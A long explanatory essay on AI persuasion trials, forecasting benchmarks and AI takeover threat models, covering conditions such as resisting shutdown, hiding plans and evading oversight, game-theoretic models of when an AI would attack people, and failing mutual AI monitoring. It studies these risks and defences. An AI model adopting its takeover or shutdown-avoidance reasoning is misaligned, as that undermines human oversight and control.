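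People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the last of the 2026 experiments measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the human canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to an AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects on opinions don't always match effects on actions, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act politically.

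### Bigger models, better training and fading effects

An earlier set of trials tested what makes one model more persuasive than another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to models of very different sizes about 707 political issues.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Two same-sized versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

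The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants to manipulate people doesn't need a giant company's computers.

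Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This was surprising because Francesco Salvi and others had reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* earlier in 2025 that GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human debaters only when it knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics. That experiment had 900 participants, so the larger trials probably give a better estimate of how much such facts help. Neither the experiment nor the trials tested an AI with much more detailed personal information, such as a year of someone's email.

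The most persuasive set-ups were also the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Lying doesn't seem to be what made the models persuasive, though, since telling a model to make facts up didn't make it more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Accuracy seems to fall because a model that makes dozens of claims runs out of good ones.

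Persuasiveness shows no sudden plateau as models grow, but it rises logarithmically, so each equal gain requires another tenfold increase in computing power. If a model shifts opinion by 12 points and each tenfold increase adds 1.59, doubling the effect through size alone would take $10^{12/1.59}$, or about 35 million, times as much computing power. That is too far to extrapolate reliably, but it suggests that size alone won't soon produce an irresistible persuader. Better training might do more. The researchers estimated that the best combination of the methods they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed.

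Progress may also have been slow in practice. The best model in the 2025 trials moved people by nearly 12 points, and the models in the 2026 trials, most of them newer, averaged only a point or two more. The comparison is loose because the two sets of trials used different issues. One possible reason for slow progress is that people will only move so far in a quarter of an hour, whoever is talking.

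Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 trials, about 40% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants from the 2026 trials after five to ten months. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

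The fading of persuasion's effect is a serious limitation for someone who wants to change a country's politics, but it hardly matters when the goal is to persuade a person to reveal a password that afternoon. No one has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

### Deals with people who want the same thing

Participants in the persuasion trials had nothing to lose by agreeing, while players of the board game Diplomacy do. Each of the seven players controls a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, so anyone can break a promise. But it is very hard to get far without allies.

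In 2022, Meta's Cicero system played 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, a negotiation game, against people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Meta had designed it only for Diplomacy, combining a language model with a separate program that planned the moves. Researchers who ran two dozen further games in 2024 concluded that Cicero won through better tactics and still had trouble persuading and deceiving people.

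General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France against the same AI opponents. Larger models tended to score higher, though between 6% and 14% of the orders contained errors. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, did much worse at Diplomacy when the players could talk than when they could not. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, showed no such drop. Most of the models proposed deals that benefited both sides and wrote messages that matched their aims, but they lacked a skilled human negotiator's flexibility. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites a similar finding from 35 other negotiation tasks, in which GPT-4 was strong overall but struggled with subjective judgement and with adapting its strategy.

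We can't infer much about today's best systems from these older results, because those systems are far more capable than o1. But the results do show that skill at planning and skill at negotiating don't always go together, so a model's record in mathematics doesn't reliably predict how well it would hold a coalition together. Simulated international crises don't supply the missing evidence, because most of them measure how readily models escalate rather than whether they would outplay a human government.

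*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) is a newer test of strategy that involves no conversation. It gave each model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. The best program, written by GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest programs written by people. This result is a poor estimate of what AI could do with a month instead of an hour. The more useful finding is that a model's score depended most on how much it had practised against strong opponents during the hour, because it couldn't practise that way against a real government.

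### Forecasting the news

AI has improved fastest at forecasting, and here the comparison with experts is closest. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

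ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives scores of 0.117 for a leading model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later, where lower is better. At that rate, the institute expected AI to match the superforecasters around November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was slightly ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

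Critics have two good objections. The first is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to compare them with today's systems by statistical extrapolation, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses this problem, though Good Judgment is not neutral, since it sells superforecasters' services. The second is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's current price when they answer a market question, so a program that just copied the price would look very skilled on those questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that as of August none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably improved on that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

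Tests on past questions are weaker still, because a system may find the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on earlier ForecastBench rounds, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a small share of the system's search results contained information from after the event.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids most of these problems by having people and AI "bots" answer the same new questions in the same season, with the human forecasts hidden from the bots. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, using a score based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson,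 2026), published on 1 December, reports a latest score of −0.26, which is almost level with the professionals.

People still have a small advantage as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot over the summer, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) withdrew that claim this August, when bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open tournament.

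Forecasting skill clearly rises as models improve, but less consistently than the yearly averages suggest. In the spring, Metaculus gave 65 bots much the same instructions and varied the model behind them. GPT-5.1 came first, GPT-5.2 third and o3, a much older model, fourth, with wide margins of error. All ten of the season's best bots came from outside developers, who had built their own systems for finding news and combining several forecasts. Nobody yet knows how much better than human experts a forecaster could be before its only remaining errors were due to chance. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons, that will show it is possible to do better than the experts, but if they stay level for years, there may be little room for improvement.

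### "What happens if I do this?"

A typical question in the spring tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. But someone planning against an opponent needs what Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls conditional forecasts, such as how the army would react if the power went out, or whether a minister would resign if a certain letter leaked. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is improving gradually but still hasn't caught up with the top superforecasters.

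It is also hard to check whether anyone is good at this, because events happen only once. If the power stays on, nobody learns what the army would have done if the power had failed. The institute's researchers are getting round this by using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which they can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

Alexander also writes that the usual forecasting methods break down when the subject is AI itself. This summer the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, and OpenAI published a solution in September. Good forecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when nothing similar has. A takeover attempt would be unprecedented too, so both the system planning it and its opponents would struggle to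 forecast how it would go.

Governments can also buy the same kind of AI forecasting that a hostile system might use, so parity with human experts gives neither side much of a lead. AI persuasion is harder for defenders to use, because having their own persuasive chatbot doesn't stop an employee from listening to someone else's.

### From a survey to an institution

How much an AI's persuasiveness helps it against an institution depends on how many people it has to win over and whether it can choose them. If a dangerous action needed three officials to sign, and each was as persuadable as the participants who started out opposed in the 2026 trials, the AI would get all three signatures about 11% of the time ($0.48^3$) and the best group of human persuaders about 4% ($0.34^3$). Requiring more signatures lowers both success rates but widens the AI's relative lead.

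If an attacker needs only one person out of 300 to hand over a password, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the attacker succeeds about 95% of the time. The trials measured average effects, so they provide little evidence about the most gullible person in a group. They are more informative about cases where an attacker must persuade most of a group, such as a committee, than about cases where any one person is enough, such as a help desk.

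Most of the differences between officials and survey participants make officials harder to persuade. Officials can check a claim, ask a colleague or refuse to talk. The trials concerned opinions on which people had little at stake, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on public policy and on participants in the US and UK.

Merely expecting manipulation may do little to help people resist it. Participants in an experiment before the 2024 US election knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris still moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Researchers have also not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

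Procedural limits look more promising than relying on people to be suspicious. Since the AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write short messages slowly, an institution could limit how much an untrusted system may say to decision-makers and have somebody else check each claim. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because at human speed the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion. It would also sacrifice much of the benefit of using AI, since organisations use it largely for the amount of work it can produce.

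The trials also paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. At present this protects people, since the trusted adviser is usually human, but the protection would weaken if staff came to rely on an AI system that had given them good advice for years. People who check an AI system's work may be especially exposed to persuasion, because they often have to read the system's own explanation of what it did and why. None of these trials tested anyone in that position.

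## What defeating humanity would take

An AI system that can change a stranger's mind in 15 minutes is still far from controlling the world. What more it would have to do depends on what counts as defeating humanity, and people who argue about AI takeover often have different outcomes in mind.

### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three outcomes. Extinction means no human is left alive. Irreversible collapse means people survive but can never rebuild a working civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may still be numerous, healthy and rich.

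Human extinction is very hard to bring about. People live in almost every environment on Earth, and they can notice a threat and respond to it. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children. A disaster that killed billions could fall far short of that. Anyone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never reorganise, since even a century without recovery wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

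Disempowering humanity requires much less destruction than killing everyone. But living people can try to take power back, so whoever rules them has to keep defeating their attempts.

Since an AI takeover doesn't require extinction, even a conclusive argument that AI couldn't kill everyone would leave open whether it could take over.

### Six conditions

A system's cognitive performance is how well it solves problems, and its effective power is what it can cause to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats effective power as the joint result of cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with others, and the institutions and controls around the system. Changing any of the others can change a system's power without making it cleverer. For example, an AI that can only read a company's database can't corrupt it, but it can once someone gives it write access.

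A system that set out to defeat humanity against resistance would have to meet roughly six conditions:

1. It needs access to the world through software, machines or people who act on what it tells them.
2. It needs resources, such as computing power, energy, money and equipment, and has to keep getting them.
3. It has to persist, which means pursuing its plan for as long as the plan takes, despite updates, restarts and attempts to switch it off.
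4. Its copies, any other AI systems involved and its human helpers have to coordinate without giving the plan away.
5. Human safeguards have to fail, because people don't notice what is happening, notice too late or can't agree what to do.
6. It has to survive without willing human labour, which means that machines, or people it controls, keep its power stations running and its chips in supply.

Not every AI disaster would need all six. A person could do terrible damage with an AI that had no plans of its own, and a single bad action might cause a disaster if important systems were fragile.

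The six conditions aren't independent, because a system with money can rent computers and pay helpers, and helpers can give it access to more money. If a system had an even chance of meeting each condition and the chances were independent, it would meet all six only about 1.6% of the time. If meeting any one condition always meant meeting the others, the chance would be 50%. A long list of conditions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than multiplying their chances would suggest, though it does show where people could stop an attempt.

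Today's systems appear unable to defeat humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The strongest models now available came out after that judgement. According to the article, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

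### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the think tank RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, proposed the study and describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as success.

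They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even a war using every nuclear warhead in the world would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They judged a deliberately caused pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though the main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off when they saw what was happening. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, since some people could move to places that were still habitable. Much more powerful greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to produce them on an industrial scale without being stopped.

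Human extinction would be hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

They also identified four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
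- the ability to keep going after society had collapsed, with no humans to support it

The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. They thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. They favour fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would help whether the threat came from an AI or from people. They don't recommend stopping AI development, because people value its benefits.

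The researchers set out to defend a sceptical hypothesis and found two dangers that they couldn't dismiss, although the study is often cited as reassuring. The study can't rule out other dangers, because three people can examine only the ones they think of. But "plausible" here is far from likely, because every scenario required the AI to gain control of large physical systems first, and the study doesn't show that it could.

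The claim that an AI would have to aim for human extinction to cause it is doubtful. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by turning their habitats into farmland, and an AI that kept expanding its use of land and energy could do the same to people if they could not stop it. The claim may hold for a quick extinction by the methods RAND considered, since none of them could happen by accident.

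Another objection, from a commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, is that loss of control would come before extinction and make it much easier. An AI that already ruled could take as long as it liked and order some people to act against others. Isolated communities might survive a sudden pandemic, but they would be much less safe from a ruler with centuries to find them. This is a good reason not to treat the difficulty of sudden extinction as protection against an AI that has already taken control, but it doesn't explain how the AI would take control.

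An AI that still depended on human technicians would need to keep them alive. It could take over while it still needed them, though, because people could go on running the power stations for it, as Cortés's allies went on growing food.

### The cost of fighting

Even an AI that could win might prefer not to fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war, a standard theory from political science, to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting.

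Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1. If they go to war, the AI wins with probability $p$, the war destroys a fraction $d$ of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, war gives the AI $p(1-d)$ and humanity $(1-p)(1-d)$. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI can expect 0.24 from fighting and humanity 0.56. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44 is better for both than war.

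This argument makes peace look likely, but the terms could still be bad for humanity. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning a war, humanity could expect only 0.08 of what there was to divide by fighting, so it would do better to accept any larger share. Humanity could therefore avoid war and still lose nine-tenths of the total.

Deals can also fail. If each side believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 0.56 from war and demand at least that much, but together those demands exceed the total of 1 available to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements about who would win are especially likely between humans and AI systems, because there is no earlier war of this kind to judge by and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile.

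Trust is a bigger problem, because if AI keeps getting stronger, it can demand better terms later, whatever it promises now. People who foresee this may decide to fight while they still can, and an AI that expects them to may strike first. An off-switch is particularly hard to bargain over, because agreeing to one changes who would win the next dispute.

Goldstein also worries that a war with an AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often recognise the same limits without discussing them, such as stopping at a coastline or not attacking civilians. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people might have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs.

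Whether attacking humanity is worthwhile for an AI depends on how much reward it expects from cooperating. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) imagines an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period it keeps running. It values each period at 99% of the one before, and people have a 1% chance of switching it off for good in each period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control, after which nobody can switch it off, is worth 99 units minus whatever it loses in the fight, so the AI attacks unless it would lose more than about 49 units.

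Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, which is what premise 3 is supposed to establish. If a failed attempt meant permanent shutdown, the same AI would need at least a 51% chance of success to justify attacking, even if fighting itself caused it no losses. But if the chance of shutdown were 10% per period, cooperation would be worth only about 9 units, and a 10% chance of success would justify an attack. People are therefore safer when an attack looks hopeless or the AI has a lot to lose.

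None of this helps much against an AI that is overwhelmingly stronger. Goldstein excludes such systems because they would lose almost nothing in a fight and so would have little reason to negotiate, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill.

### Why a much stronger AI might still leave people something

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Thompson (2026), considers the harder case of an AI that is far stronger than people, gives no weight to their welfare and wants as much as it can get. Thompson gradually removes humanity's protections from the scenario to see what would still restrain the AI. In the paper's running example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

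At first, governments can still punish the AI. It would most like to steal the zinc and go unpunished, then to buy it, and least like to steal it and be punished. So it buys the zinc if it expects punishment. The threat of punishment is credible only if governments can enforce the law against the AI and would be better off doing so than tolerating the theft.

Thompson then supposes that no government can touch the AI, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. People can't resist the local AI, but they can move some of their production to a rival's area. The local AI can steal everything now or skim off a smaller amount in every period. Let $S$ be what it gets from stealing everything, $T$ what it gets per period from skimming, and $s$ what it gets in each later period if people have fled. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values the next period's income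 compared with this one's. Skimming for ever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$, and stealing is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. Skimming is at least as good when

$$\delta(S-s) \geq S-T$$

With $S$ = 10, $T$ = 6 and $s$ = 2, skimming is worth at least as much to the AI as stealing if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. If $\delta$ is 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing only 28. People lose some of their zinc each period but keep the rest. This works only if people can leave, at least one rival takes less, and the AIs don't agree to stop people moving.

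When the AI has no rival, people have nowhere else to go. For this case, Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft benefits when the subjects produce more. People who expect to lose everything stop making more than they need, so a patient ruler taxes them but leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. The same inequality applies, with $T$ now the tax and $s$ what the AI can take from a ruined population. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient. He warns that designing AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more destructive.

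Taxation depends on human work being worth something to the AI. Thompson argues that it could be, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at mining zinc might leave the mining to them and use its own computing power for something more valuable. The outcome could still be grim. Thompson accepts that the argument applies equally to slavery, in which a patient owner would keep workers fed and healthy so that they produced more.

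In Thompson's last case, the AI has one opportunity to take from people and no stake in their future output. People protect themselves by making only what they need to live on, which leaves very little to steal, so an AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. Let $E$ be what the AI gains from the trade, $I$ what it gains from ignoring people and doing something else, and $\beta$ how much it values getting the zinc later relative to getting it now. The AI pays if $\beta \geq I/E$. If $E$ is 5 and $I$ is 4, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people and leaves them poor. This result requires that the AI can't force people to work and doesn't want the land, metals and power stations that already exist.

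Thompson says humanity's welfare gets worse with each case. But by the model's payoffs, people do better trading with a patient AI in the last case than paying taxes to one that rules them. The model's more important conclusion is that an AI plunders without restraint only if people can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is too impatient to care about their future output.

All four cases assume that the AI wants something people make. Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't, and thinks it would have little reason to steal. It might still do great damage as a side effect, and Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to do less. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing they could produce. If they owned something else it wanted, such as land, the AI could take it.

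### When the AI no longer needs people

Critics of these arguments dispute this point. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that trade protects people only while the AI depends on what they supply or they can hurt it.

Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that an AI could still produce without any human help. If it cut people off, it would lose the remaining fraction, $1-\theta$. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore never give them more than that share of the world's resources to keep them cooperating. Suppose people need a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If $\theta$ is 0.8, the AI could give them up to a fifth, so they could end up better off than before. If $\theta$ is 0.95, it would give them at most a twentieth, which would leave them worse off.

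The threat of damage adds to what people can demand. If they could destroy 8% of the AI's potential output, they could demand up to 13% even with $\theta$ at 0.95. But if its output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, the threat would add only 0.8 percentage points, and they could no longer get their tenth.

People also might not get the most that the AI would be willing to give. An AI with a strong bargaining position would pay just enough to keep them working, which may be less than they had before AI existed.

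Comparative advantage doesn't solve this problem. It implies that people can add something to the AI's output, but not that they add more than it costs to keep them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but it no longer paid to feed so many of them.

Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will need people less and less. If new kinds of work that only humans can do kept appearing, people's leverage could last. An independent AI might also leave people alone, since greater ability makes it easier to avoid people as well as to defeat them. Humans could probably exterminate a great many jellyfish, but usually they avoid them by swimming somewhere else. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything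 of theirs. He worries about an AI with goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, which would have a use for every field and power station that people kept for themselves.

Mohseni's argument is stronger for the long run, because trade can't protect people who have nothing to offer. Thompson's model is more useful for the earlier period, when an AI is strong but still needs miners, electricians and chip factories. People have the most bargaining power then, so Mohseni recommends making commitments that bind future AI while people can still stop its development. However, a commitment offers little protection if a later system can find a way out of it.

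### What people have on their side

People own the data centres, chip factories and power lines that an AI needs, and can in principle turn them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach all the parts that matter and can shut them down without causing something worse.

Dependence on AI can make that last requirement very hard to meet. If hospitals, banks and the electricity grid all ran on one AI system, a government could have the legal right and the physical means to switch it off and still be unable to accept the consequences. Keeping older systems working, and staff who know how to use them, would put the government in a much better position. Whether it does this depends on budgets and planning, however intelligent the AI is.

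People also have an advantage in numbers. There are about eight billion of them, although hundreds of millions of AI copies would reduce that advantage, and numbers help only if people act together. Mohseni shows how division can destroy leverage even when an AI depends completely on what people supply. If several countries can each supply the same chips, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price falls until none of them gains anything from selling. They would have to act as a single seller to keep their bargaining power. If one country or company controlled the supply, it would hold the leverage, and everyone else would depend on its choices.

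The defenders' own AI may be their most important advantage, if it keeps working for them. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems that watch one another. Suppose well-behaved systems leave people 20% of the resources they control, and badly behaved ones keep everything. When all the monitors are reliable, they catch a badly behaved system 80% of the time and take away half its resources. The expected penalty is then 40%, twice the 20% a system gains by misbehaving, so bad behaviour dies out. But if the monitors come from the same population, they become less reliable as bad behaviour spreads. Once more than half the systems are bad, the expected penalty is less than the gain, and the bad systems take over.

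Monitors should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the systems they watch. Such monitors are harder to find when many organisations build on the same few models, because their systems then share weaknesses.

Institutions are often slow because they have to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. If those steps take a month and the damage takes a day, it hardly matters how strong the institution is. Governments and companies can partly make up for this by setting limits that take effect automatically, before anybody fully understands what has gone wrong. Institutions can also learn; aviation, nuclear power and medicine, for example, all developed standards and regulators. But much of that learning followed accidents, and it was possible because the rest of the world survived them. Small AI failures could also teach people a lot, if they come before a large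 one and people act on what they learn.

Most of the defenders' weaknesses therefore don't come from being less intelligent than an AI. People can keep backups, avoid relying on a single system, agree on what to do in an emergency and keep control of important supplies. A highly intelligent opponent could exploit their failure to do these things, or try to cause it by setting groups against each other.

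### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control without an AI defeating them. Mohseni summarises an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and others that states, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers. If AI did all this work, institutions could carry on with much less regard for what most people wanted.

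*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how humanity could lose control through a series of sensible decisions. For example, a finance ministry might start using AI to draft its budgets. If the drafts were good, officials might check them less carefully. After ten years, the people who knew how to write a budget could have retired, and the other ministries could have reorganised themselves around the AI's forecasts. The minister would still sign the budget and could legally reject it, but would have nobody who could write another. If the same thing happened in courts, banks, armies and newspapers, elected leaders could keep all their formal powers but have very little influence over events.

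In this scenario, the AI doesn't outwit anyone or need a secret plan, and it may have no goals that conflict with people's. Premises 2 and 3 are about winning a conflict, so this could happen even if both are false. Intelligence still matters, but mainly because people are more willing to hand decisions to a system that makes them well.

This argument is weakest in its claim that disempowerment would be permanent. People often delegate decisions without losing the power to take them back. They can dismiss their lawyers and accountants, for example, even though they can't properly check their work. A finance ministry could train new staff, even if it took years and the first few budgets were bad. To show that disempowerment would be permanent, someone has to explain why people wouldn't take back control once they noticed what they had lost. One possible reason is that a country that returned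 to slower human decisions might fall behind countries that didn't. Another is that the people who still had influence, such as the owners of the AI systems, might not want to change things. In that case, most of humanity would have lost power to other humans.

The gradual route could also lead to a conflict and change its outcome. An AI with hostile aims would struggle to seize power stations, banks and the army from people determined to keep them, but it would have a much easier time if it were already running them when the conflict began.

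## Whether such scenarios are too hypothetical to weigh

No AI has ever taken over a country, and many people think that is reason enough to ignore the possibility. Some of them doubt that anyone could build such a system, or that anyone could put a sensible probability on a takeover. Some complain that believers have an answer to every objection. Others object mainly to the idea's effects, because they think it distracts people from real problems or lets a tiny chance of an enormous disaster justify almost any precaution.

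### Nobody knows how to build one

*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to build machines too capable for people to control, or even whether such machines are possible. Newport, a computer scientist, thinks that many key inventions are missing and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will supply the missing ideas by designing better models. Newport dismisses this as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) likewise traces Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the forecast *AI 2027* back to Good and Bostrom's reasoning, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment.

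An argument's age doesn't affect whether it is sound, and this one has become less speculative with time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. The lack of a blueprint is also less reassuring for AI than for a bridge. Nobody knew how to write a program that settles famous conjectures, but developers trained large models and then found that the models could do it.

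Newport could still be right that something essential is missing, but that is an objection to premise 1, that people can build such a system. It doesn't address what would happen if they did.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, is sceptical too, but it sets out the believers' case fairly. A motorcycle can outrun a cheetah, which might surprise someone who had only ever seen animals, because evolution could never have produced a motorcycle directly. In the same way, no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and Cegłowski says nobody knows how to find out which.

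### Setting fire to the sky

Cegłowski begins with a hypothetical catastrophe that people did manage to assess. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse:

$$^{14}\mathrm{N} + {}^{14}\mathrm{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\mathrm{Mg} + \alpha + 17.7\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

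The reaction produces a magnesium nucleus, a helium nucleus ($\alpha$) and a lot of energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the fusion would spread around the world.

Nobody had ever exploded a nuclear bomb, so the physicists had no earlier cases to count, but they didn't need any. The reaction could spread only if the burning nitrogen produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it. They understood both processes well enough to compare them, and could assume the worst about anything they hadn't measured. They found a satisfactory margin of safety.

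So it can be sensible to investigate a catastrophe that has never happened, and sometimes possible to rule it out. But no one can do the same calculation for AI, because there is no known equation for how much a given gain in intelligence adds to a system's chance of beating people. Nobody knows what worst case to assume, since the ceiling on intelligence is unknown. And unlike nitrogen, an AI may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested.

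Predictions based on good physics can still be wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo produced an explosion about two and a half times as large as predicted, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, it offers little reassurance.

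### No reliable probability

Without a theory like the physicists', it is hard to see where a probability of AI takeover could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic. (They later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.)

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. People have tried this for AI, using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people could build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

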